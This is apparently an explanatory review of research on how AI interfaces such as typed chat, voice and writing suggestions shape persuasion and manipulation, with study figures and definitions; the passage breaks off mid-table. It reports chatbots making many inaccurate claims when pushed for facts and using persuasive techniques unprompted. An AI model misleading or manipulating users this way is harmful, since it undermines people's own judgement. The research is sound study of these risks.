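# How the design of AI interfaces affects persuasion, trust and manipulation

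## What an interface contributes to persuasion

AI persuasion research studies how, and how far, artificial intelligence systems change what people believe and do. Most of its experiments use typed chat with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write more of it. People also meet these models as voices on the telephone, animated faces, companions in an app, shopping assistants and software that finishes their sentences. Two such products may use the same model but have different interfaces. An interface is everything through which a person and an AI system exchange information, including the channel, the layout, the timing and length of replies, any visible character and the buttons. How well a model argues is a separate question from how much of a system's power to persuade, win trust or manipulate comes from its interface rather than its words.

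### One argument, four deliveries

The same argument can reach people through different interfaces. One example is the argument that charging drivers to enter a city centre cuts traffic and pays for buses. One person reads it as a paragraph on a web page, which researchers call a static message because the reader cannot reply to it. Another types objections into a chat window, and a language model answers each one. A third hears the argument by phone from a synthetic voice. A fourth person, a student, is writing an essay on traffic when the word processor suggests a sentence in grey type saying that the charge would pay for better buses. The student presses a key to add it to the essay.

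The argument for the charge is the same each time, but these people are in different positions. The reader can reread the paragraph and leave at any moment, but can't get a doubt answered. The person on the phone can ask anything, but can't skim and has to hang up on a voice to leave. The student may not notice an argument, and the claim now appears in the essay as the student's own.

| Feature | Paragraph | Typed chat | Phone call | Suggested sentence |
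|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Text | Text | Speech | Text inside the user's own draft |
| Turn-taking | None | Alternating messages | Alternating speech, with interruptions | User types, system proposes, user accepts or ignores |
| Length and speed | Fixed length, at the reader's pace | Hundreds of words, almost at once | No faster than speech | A few words, almost at once |
| Human-like cues | Usually none | A name, "I", stated feelings | The same, plus a voice | Usually none |
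| Memory | None | This chat, sometimes earlier ones | This call, sometimes earlier ones | The draft, sometimes older writing |
| Who starts | The reader | Usually the user | Either side | The system |
| Advice or action | Advice | Advice, or action if the system has tools | Advice, or action if the system has tools | Puts words directly into the user's text |

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, catalogues several of these features. Under anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in things that are not human, it lists first-person pronouns, names, job titles such as "tutor", simulated emotion and prosody (the rhythm and intonation of speech). It adds gaze, facial expression and gesture for systems with a body or an on-screen figure. Under personalisation,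 it lists the retention of facts about the user. Many entries come from older research on robots, computers and human persuaders, so the catalogue is better read as hypotheses about language models than as measured effects.

*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) offers one account of how a feature like memory could add to persuasion without adding an argument. It treats a system's output as testimony. A new statement shifts a belief more when its source seems reliable, and less when the person already holds the belief firmly. Memory, a stable persona and an agreeable manner are "dials" that can each make the source seem more reliable, and so make the same statement more persuasive. Reply length may work this way too. The paper cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer answers raised users' confidence even when the extra material was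 no more accurate. The account is a theoretical proposal based on clinical reports and other researchers' experiments.

The last two rows of the table matter for other reasons. People usually choose the subject when they open a chat, but they don't choose it when a suggestion appears mid-sentence. A system that can act may not need to change anyone's mind. For example, an assistant with permission to make purchases can buy a product it recommends even if the user's opinion of the product hasn't changed.

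### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means trying to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. For example, a doctor who explains a drug's benefits and risks is persuading, while a salesman who invents a deadline is manipulating. Many kinds of influence fall between the two, and philosophers have not agreed on where the boundary lies.

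*The Ethics of Manipulation*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2018, substantially revised March 2026), groups most accounts into three families, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. The bypassing-reason account has trouble explaining nagging and peer pressure, since the target knows what is going on. A broader version, which counts any non-rational influence, would include showing someone a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs or dressing up for a job interview. The trickery account covers Iago's treatment of Othello but leaves out emotional blackmail, which the pressure account includes, though that one misses quiet deception. Joining the accounts with an "or" covers more cases but does not explain what they have in common, and some philosophers have concluded that no strict definition exists.

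One of the encyclopedia's hard cases is a surgeon telling a patient the odds of an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. The surgeon must put the figure one way or the other, just as the designer of a screen must put some option at the top. The encyclopedia argues that an unavoidable choice can still be manipulative. It gives the example of a man on a crowded train, who cannot help bumping into people but does wrong if he uses the crush to shove a rival out of the door.

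El-Sayed and colleagues made the main attempt to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation in generative AI, defining each as a kind of output. A rationally persuasive output is one that a system generates and communicates "in a manner likely to convince" users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences, and that does so by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is also generated and communicated in a manner likely to convince, but it works by misrepresenting information or by exploiting heuristics (mental shortcuts) and cognitive biases (the systematic errors that shortcuts produce). To count as manipulative, it must also do this in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making.

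The wording does not require that the system, or anyone else, intend to persuade. This is useful because a system can influence people without being told to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, talking with a language model shifted opinions relative to a control group even without explicit instructions to persuade.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They argue that manipulation always involves a harmful process, because it damages the person's autonomy whatever happens next. Honest persuasion can also lead to harmful outcomes. For example, sound advice about diet may end in an eating disorder. Lawmakers tend to focus on outcomes, as the European Union's AI Act does with its test of significant harm. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between persuasion and manipulation "is hard to sustain in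 practice". A fitness coach, for example, might cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise calls the distinction "contentious" in practice.

Klenk (2024) raises a deeper difficulty in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. The paper appeared shortly before the DeepMind definition and criticises earlier ones, but much of the criticism also applies to DeepMind's. People accept testimony from credible sources without working through the evidence, and this shortcut is mostly harmless. A test based on heuristics will therefore count a great deal of innocent influence as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues' last condition, that decision-making is degraded, excludes most of it. But the definition then depends almost entirely on that condition, and Klenk doubts that anyone can check it from the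 text. For example, "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or an ordinary reminder. This is awkward for a definition of outputs, particularly since El-Sayed and colleagues suggest classifiers that would detect manipulation in text.

On Klenk's alternative account, influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect and the person or process behind it did not choose the means in order to show someone good reasons. This fits interfaces fairly well. A company may let software test two versions of a page and keep whichever sells more, and the winner may be a dark pattern, a design that steers users towards what benefits the provider and against their own interests, even though nobody set out to build one. The account is hard to apply in practice because outsiders can rarely find out why a design was chosen.

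A model's use of manipulative techniques may predict who changes their mind less well than one would expect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the DeepMind definition of manipulation in a study of 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. It measured how often a model used manipulative cues and, separately, how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the amount of change. A model can persuade people with few manipulative cues or fail with many, so a study that measures only the cues or only the change cannot reliably infer the other.

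### Three theories behind the experiments

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people respond to computers and other media as they respond to people. On this view, which their followers call "computers are social actors", users apply social rules such as politeness even to a machine they know is a machine. Adding a voice, a face or a name to an interface should therefore raise trust, even if the words stay the same. But social responses can also be unfriendly. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (2026), Wardle, Brown and Scales draw on transcripts they read from DebunkBot, a chatbot that Costello and colleagues built to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed it as one might dismiss a gullible acquaintance, including one who wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine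 and rainbows."

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes how persuasion depends on "elaboration", the amount of thought a person gives to a message. People think more when they care about the subject and are able to concentrate. When they think carefully, strong arguments persuade them and weak ones fail. Otherwise, they rely on peripheral cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise or the number of points. An interface can affect both how much people think and which cues they see. For example, people can't reread a phone call, and a rapid stream of text leaves them little time to think of objections. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) connects this model to manipulation through emotional framing, which can influence people through such cues instead of the merits of the argument.

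Evidence is mixed on whether chatbots prompt careful or superficial thinking. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports typed conversations about British policy in which the persuader was either an AI system or a person. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to participants' sense that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). This suggests superficial processing. But the model predicts that opinions formed with little thought fade sooner, and when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems had kept 14% of their immediate effect and the human persuaders 5%. Both shares are small, and the human one is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the comparison rules out little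 beyond a much faster fade for AI.

Persuasion knowledge is what people learn about how persuaders operate from a lifetime of advertisements and sales pitches. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out the idea for consumer research in 1994. Once shoppers recognise a compliment as a sales tactic, they discount it or walk away. This defence depends on noticing the tactic, so a sentence suggested inside one's own essay should be far less likely to trigger it than a chat window with a shop's logo on top. Suspicion can also spread. Wardle and colleagues mention research in which one deceptive advertising campaign made people suspicious of advertising in general, and they wonder about the DebunkBot participants who said, in one form or another, that liberals program all chatbots. For a phone call, the theory and Reeves and Nass's work suggest different reactions, since a warm human voice may invite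 trust or may put people off because it sounds like telemarketing.

### How researchers measure an effect

In a typical experiment, a participant rates their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns the participant to a persuasive message or conversation, or to a comparison group. The participant reads, types or talks, and then rates the statement again.

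Random assignment makes groups alike, on average, in everything except what they receive, including traits nobody thought to measure. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026) examined 957 debates between business students and an AI opponent, but the students chose whether to use voice or text. Most used both over the term, which makes the comparison fairer, but a student might still have picked voice for the cases they found easiest to talk about. The researchers therefore make no strict causal claim about the effect of using voice rather than text.

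The comparison group deals with another problem, which is that ratings drift when people answer the same question twice. Hackenburg and colleagues gave theirs a chat with an AI system on a neutral, non-political topic. Suppose 1,000 people rate the city-centre charge, and half of them then discuss it with a chatbot while the other half discuss cooking. In the first half the average goes from 48 to 60. In the cooking half it goes from 48 to 50. The persuasive effect is the first change minus the second:

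(60 − 48) − (50 − 48) = 10 percentage points.

An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest did not move. It does not mean that 10% of people changed their minds.

A confidence interval shows how precise such an estimate is. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points in each group of 500, the standard error of the difference is √(20²/500 + 20²/500), or about 1.26. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 7.5 to 12.5. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. With only 50 people in each group, the interval would run from about 2 to 18, which is consistent with either a trivial effect or a huge one. Published studies usually refine the estimate with a statistical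 model that adjusts for each person's starting opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, found an effect of 4.7 points, with an interval from 3.3 to 6.1, when ordinary crowd workers did the persuading.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. It stops researchers from trying twenty analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments but not the later follow-up, which is one more reason to be cautious about the figures on fading.

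Studies do not always measure persuasion in the same unit. *The AI's Poker Face* used a scale from −5 to 5, and the largest shift was 0.96, equivalent to nearly 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. That figure is a difference in the share of people who signed, so it cannot be compared directly with a shift in average agreement. The same experiments found that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were uncorrelated across conditions, so an interface that is better at changing opinions may be no better at increasing signatures or sales.

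### Why the channel is hard to isolate

Changing the channel of a message usually also changes its content and the time people spend with it, which makes the effect of the channel itself hard to isolate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared a chat with a static 200-word message by the same model. Chat moved opinion by 2.94 points more with GPT-4o and by 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5. The comparison was large and randomised, so there is little doubt that the chats were more persuasive. But persuasive chats in these experiments averaged seven turns and nine minutes, while 200 words take about a minute to read. People who chatted got more arguments, more time with them and answers to their own objections, and the comparison does not show which of these caused the difference. The study by Akbulut and colleagues has the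 same problem, because its comparison group turned over printed-style information cards while the others conversed.

Moving an AI conversation from text to speech changes throughput, which is how much text a speaker produces in a given time, and probably claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments wrote 294 words per reply on average, which would take about two minutes to say aloud at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. Few callers would listen to a reply that long, so a telephone version would have to shorten the replies or lengthen the call.

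Researchers comparing speech with text can try to control for differences in wording, pace and number of claims. One way is to read a fixed script aloud to some people and show it to others, which equalises the words but removes the back-and-forth of a conversation. Another is to limit how much the system says and how quickly it replies. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) held one version of their AI to about 55 words a message and a delay of about 92 seconds, close to the pace of human debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted version, and was 4.2 points less persuasive. This is good evidence that throughput matters within typed chat, but throughput was not the only difference, since participants also found the slower version more human-like and less enjoyable. A third option is to count the claims and adjust for them statistically.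 However, if speech persuades less because it leaves room for fewer claims, the adjustment removes part of the effect being studied.

Wardle and colleagues ask whether the treatment in a chatbot trial is the prompt, the model, or the conversation that participant and system produce together. In the DebunkBot study, one paragraph of instructions led to 1,401,466 words of replies, and no two participants read the same text.

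Whether a comparison of interfaces should hold content constant depends on its purpose. A health service choosing between a phone line and a chat window wants to compare them as people would actually use them, including the shorter replies of the spoken version. A study of whether a human voice is persuasive in itself needs to present the same claims over the same number of minutes and change only the voice.

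## Text chat: dialogue, length and speed of replies

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether chatting with a chatbot persuades people more than reading a text. The obvious reason to expect a chat to be more persuasive is that a chatbot can address the objection holding a particular person back, while a leaflet gives every reader the same reasons.

### Chatting compared with reading

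The largest comparison, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), tested chats against a 200-word message as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Chats moved opinion about 3 points more than the message, which made them 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Those percentages imply that a message moved opinion by about 7 points and a chat by a little over 10. A text that takes about a minute to read therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

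Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation over single messages. They ran two preregistered experiments in the United States, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's own position in one of four ways: a single generic message, a single message tailored to the person, a six-turn argument or a six-turn "motivational interview". Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. The researchers predicted that persuasion would increase in that order, but the two kinds of message and the six-turn argument had similar effects, mostly between 2.5 and 4 points, and the interview was often the weakest.

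The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have noticed a gap of 3. But all their effects were smaller than the British ones. If a message moves people by 2.5 to 4 points and a chat is 41% to 52% more persuasive, the expected gap is between 1 and 2 points, which is near the limit of what their experiments could detect. Still, the single messages sometimes did better than the conversations, which one wouldn't expect if chat had an advantage that was too small to detect.

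The British chats also lasted longer, at nine minutes on average, while Argyle and colleagues' participants spent a few minutes at most. A vaccine trial at the University of Pennsylvania controlled time more closely. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) recruited 1,297 parents whose children had not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical and other cancers, or who were unsure. One group got nothing. The other three spent at least three minutes either reading 589 to 680 words of official health information, chatting with GPT-4o in its usual style, or chatting with it in a conversational style limited to three sentences per message. The model knew each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It wrote 821 words per conversation in its usual style and 373 in the conversational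 one.

The official material did at least as well as either chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues found that reading it raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 0.53 standard deviations, a unit based on how much parents' answers varied. The wordier chatbot raised it by 0.48 and the brief one by 0.33. After 45 days, only the official material still had a detectable effect, of 0.17, though the number of parents answering had fallen to 893 and the researchers warn that they may have missed small differences. None of the three raised the number of parents who reported vaccinating their child. More parents also dropped out of the two chatbot groups, where 39 and 33 started the session but left without answering the main question, compared with 9 in the reading group.

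Sehgal and colleagues contrast their result with that of another American trial, in which a chatbot did better than a government brochure on the same vaccine. Parents in that trial spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and they answered the final questions in the same sitting.

Spending more time with an AI doesn't always make it more persuasive. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial with 915 American adults who had never been screened for colorectal cancer. A single AI-written message and a chatbot that used motivational interviewing each raised people's intention to take a stool test by about 13 points, compared with 7.5 for material written by experts. People spent about three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the message, but the difference between their effects was not significant.

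Smaller studies add little evidence either way. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), Israelis either discussed five policy questions with a GPT-4 bot on Telegram or read a paragraph by the bot on each question. The chatters changed 19.2% of their answers and the readers 18.4%. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between eight comparisons that used one-off messages and four that used conversations (p = 0.525), but four comparisons are too few to settle the question.

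| Topic | Text to read | Conversation | Did the conversation persuade more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British political issues | 200 words, about a minute | 7 turns, 9 minutes | Yes, by 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| Immigration and schools, US | One message | 6 turns, a few minutes at most | No clear difference |
| HPV vaccine | 589–680 words, at least 3 minutes | 373 or 821 words from the chatbot, at least 3 minutes | No |
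| Cancer screening, US | One message | About 3 minutes longer than the message | No clear difference |
| Israeli policy questions | One paragraph per question | Telegram chat, no set length | No clear difference, in a small sample |

Length and time explain much of the disagreement between studies. Chat was clearly more persuasive than reading where people spent many times longer chatting, but not where the times were close. The cancer trial is the exception, and it suggests that the content of the extra minutes also matters. A chatbot that conducts a motivational interview mostly asks questions, and in Argyle and colleagues' experiments the interviewing version offered no new information or arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments also suggest that content matters, since a prompt based on "deep canvassing", which relies on listening and sharing personal experience, was less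 persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

The vaccine trial doesn't fit this account perfectly either, because the wordier chatbot wrote more than the leaflets contained and still did no better. But the leaflets differed from the chats in more than format. Health agencies wrote them, so they were probably more carefully worded than GPT-4o's messages, and parents may have trusted them more.

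None of these trials isolates the effect of replying to a person's objections. To measure it, researchers could show one group a transcript of somebody else's conversation. Those readers would see the same number of words and could take the same time over them, but would get no replies to their own objections. Until someone runs that comparison with a large sample, the safest reading is that a long, informative conversation persuades more than a short text, and that the benefit of interaction itself could be small.

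### Slowing the AI down

The best evidence on which features of a chat persuade comes from Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), who tested whether expert humans could out-argue language models. Participants were not told whether they were chatting with a person or a machine.

The toughest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they performed relative to the AI. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

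The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by improving the debaters and handicapping the AI.

Forty-three of the human debaters had eight hours with a coaching tool meant to improve their performance. They could question the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

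To handicap the AI, the researchers held it to the debaters' pace and length of reply. The models often missed the target length, so the researchers reset it every day until the average came close to the debaters'. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Multiplying reply length by the number of turns gives a rough size for each kind of conversation. The debaters' claim count in the table below is also an estimate, calculated from their reported gain of 1.6 claims, or 54%.

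| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay | Turns | Words per conversation | Checkable claims | Effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 6.5 | About 1,900 | About 37 | About 14 points |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | About 350 | About 12 | About 10 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | About 280 | About 5 | About 10 points |

Slowing the AI cut its words by more than 80% and its claims by two-thirds, but its persuasive effect by only about 30%. One reason is that the short replies were denser, with about 3.4 claims per hundred words compared with 1.9 in the long ones. Another is that each extra claim seems to add less persuasion. The slowed AI made 12 claims and had an effect of nearly 10 points, while the fast version made 25 more claims and had an effect only about 4 points larger.

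The number of turns doesn't explain the fast AI's lead, since it was about six and a half for both versions. Total time probably doesn't explain it either. Participants spent nearly ten minutes just waiting for the slowed AI (6.4 replies at 92 seconds each), while reading 1,900 words at 250 words a minute takes about eight minutes.

The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Testing long replies sent after a delay and short replies sent immediately would help separate the two. The vaccine trial offers a weak hint that length matters. Its two chatbots used the same model and the same minimum time, and the one that wrote less than half as many words had the smaller effect. However, the two estimates were imprecise, and their intervals overlap widely.

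Some of the humans' disadvantage came from the design of the chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. The human persuaders also couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign volunteer who could paste prepared answers would be much faster. The experiment therefore measures the AI's lead over people who must write every message from scratch, and that lead may be smaller where people can paste.

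### Claims, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues argue from their 2026 experiments that the speed and length of an AI's replies matter because they let it make more claims. When they slowed the AI, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion and predicted it better than the number of words did.

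Hackenburg and colleagues found similar results in 2025, when they gave models one of eight persuasion strategies. The most persuasive strategy was to provide as many facts and as much evidence as possible. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to persuade. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), written for Cornell University, summarises a study of real elections that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. When the researchers prevented the chatbot from using facts, it became much less persuasive.

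Nobody yet knows why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular person, which would also help explain why giving models information about the user added only 0.4 points in the 2025 experiments. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. This would be a peripheral cue, as described in the elaboration likelihood model. These explanations apply to systems that produce a lot of text, and hardly apply to writing assistants that suggest a few words at a time.

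The debaters' results don't fit a simple version of the theory. After coaching, they were as persuasive as the slowed AI while making fewer than half as many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared humans and AI at the same number of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, a difference just short of statistical significance. So champion debaters, at least, seem to persuade partly through something other than the number of claims they make.

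Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, provide the strongest evidence against the theory. They tested seven models on 19,145 people, on two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. They gave the models either a plain instruction to persuade or the fact-heavy instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. The fact-heavy instruction had no overall advantage. It slightly helped Claude and Grok but hurt the GPT models. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20 percentage points with the plain instruction, but by only 11 with the fact-heavy one.

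Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Heavier use of named sources and numbers was not associated with attitude change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person contact a representative, had the strongest association. This is only a correlation, and the causation may go the other way, since a chatbot is more likely to propose action to someone who already seems convinced.

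The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things in conversations of different lengths. Chen and colleagues rated how prominently a chatbot cited evidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, while Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, sourced or not. Chen and colleagues' chatbots typically wrote 614 words per conversation in one experiment and 757 in the other, well under half of what the fast AI wrote in the debating contest. Facts may matter more when a model has room for dozens of them. The evidence that claims explain the effect of throughput is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because the former rests mostly on correlations between groups. The benefit of asking for facts also did not appear with a different set of models.

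Chatbots become less accurate when they make more claims. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to provide facts, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. It therefore made nine or more inaccurate claims per conversation when told to provide facts, compared with about two otherwise. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making more claims, not the source of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. Waldron reports that David Rand, who worked on the Cornell and British studies, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

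Participants in the 2026 experiments had little sense of when a partner was making things up, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A long reply that arrives at once makes checking harder, because the reader would have to leave the chat and look up several claims before answering. Shorter replies would probably mean people see fewer false claims, but also fewer true ones.

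### How long it lasts and whether people act on it

Most of the effect in these experiments wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the 2026 experiments on policy five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 people who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the chat to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, so the AI's lead had shrunk from more than 5 points to 1.5. Together with the one-month figures from 2025, this suggests that about two-fifths of the effect remains after a month and about a seventh after most of a year, although the two studies used different models and issues.

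Participants were also unusually attentive in these conversations. Those in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour and chatted for a median of 14 minutes, longer than most people would choose to spend arguing with a chatbot about national policy. There is some evidence that payment wasn't the only reason people kept chatting, since participants in 2025 could leave after two turns with the same fee and stayed for seven on average. But they had already agreed to take part in a paid survey, and the researchers call these conditions "demanding to reproduce" outside one. A single chat that people seek out, read quickly and forget would presumably be much less persuasive. It is still unknown whether the effects of repeated chats add up or fade each time.

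A shift in attitude on a 100-point scale doesn't necessarily lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after a conversation with an AI lasting about seven minutes. A second experiment, with new persuasion strategies, raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, compared with 12.8 in the first. Of the eight strategies, the fact-heavy one was among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, with a gain of 16.2 points. The most effective at getting signatures, with a gain of 23.7 points, let the model mix all the others. Groups that reported learning more from the conversation had changed their attitudes more, but they were no more likely to sign.

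One explanation is that attitudes and actions changed in different people. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among participants who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among those who did. Someone who already agrees has little to learn from 25 more facts and may just need a push. This limits how far the results of the debating contest apply outside it. Long, fast, fact-filled replies are a good way to change opinions, but there is no evidence that they are the best way to get people to sign a petition.

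The evidence that the two kinds of effect are completely separate is weak, though. The correlations between them (0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other) come from only 15 and 8 groups. All eight strategies also produced fairly similar gains in signing, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict.

AI systems can change behaviour when the action costs little. In their last 2026 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. An AI that explained what small donations achieve raised the average gift by 21 pence. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

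The interface may also affect whether people act by making the action easier to take after the conversation. In the petition experiments, participants who agreed to sign could do so in a pop-up window straight after the chat, with a name and an email address. Vaccinating a child means finding an appointment and perhaps visiting a doctor, and none of the materials in Sehgal and colleagues' trial increased vaccination. The difference in effort can't be the full explanation, because the American parents in that trial also saw a link to a pharmacy's booking page, and the chatbots did not make them more likely to click on it.

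### Chats in which nobody asked for persuasion

In every experiment described so far, researchers told the model to persuade, but people mostly use chatbots to get information or advice. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, measured how often models use persuasive techniques in such conversations. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, using questions from four Reddit forums on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations of complicated things. A language model played the user. They told the AI to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it only minimal instructions in the rest. Another model labelled each AI turn using a list of 40 techniques.

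AI models given minimal instructions used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 turns, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same Reddit posts. The models relied mainly on appeals to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of their turns and 22.6% of the human replies. People were more likely to appeal to negative emotions or describe their own experience. The models' techniques varied by subject. In conversations about mental health, they offered encouragement in 53.1% of turns, compared with 19.6% across all topics.

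The near-100% figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the list of techniques is so broad. Giving a reason for a piece of advice counts as a logical appeal, and a helpful answer usually gives reasons. Length probably inflates the figure too, since a chatbot's reply is often several paragraphs long and has more chances to contain at least one technique than a short Reddit comment. A rate per hundred words would allow a fairer comparison. Poungpeth and colleagues also warn that using a technique doesn't show that a message persuades anyone, and their simulated users had no opinions to change.

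The audit is more useful for comparing ordinary chats with persuasive ones. When told to persuade, the models mostly did more of what they were already doing, so experiments like the debating contest may be relevant to daily use. Appeals to logic rose to 77.4% of turns, and framing (presenting a matter so as to favour one view of it) rose by 18 percentage points from 34.3%. But the share of turns that encouraged users to reflect on the question for themselves fell from about a fifth to 3.7%.

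## Spoken conversation: phone calls and voice assistants

Companies already use AI voices to sell products and collect debts by phone, so it matters whether the results from typed chat carry over to speech. Speech could change persuasion in at least three ways. A voice may make a system seem more human and so more trustworthy, as Reeves and Nass's theory predicts. A spoken conversation may leave less time to object. Talking to a machine may also be tiring, which could make persuasion easier if tired listeners stop scrutinising the argument, or harder if they stop following it. Few experiments compare speech with text directly, and their results conflict.

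### A recipe and a camera

In *Is voice really persuasive?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2022) expected voice to seem more human than text. In the summer of 2020 they randomly assigned Dutch adults to one of three versions of a virtual assistant that recommended a pasta recipe. One version used typed text, another used speech, and the third used speech and also showed the conversation on screen. All versions followed the same steps, and five of the eleven ingredients in each recipe had brand names, so the recipe was also an advertisement. The speaking versions used "Xander", a synthetic voice from the Google Chrome browser that sounds like a young man.

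The table gives the averages for the 450 people in the analysis. All the ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Text | Voice | Voice with on-screen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 203 | 113 | 134 |
| How human the assistant seemed | 4.20 | 3.59 | 3.84 |
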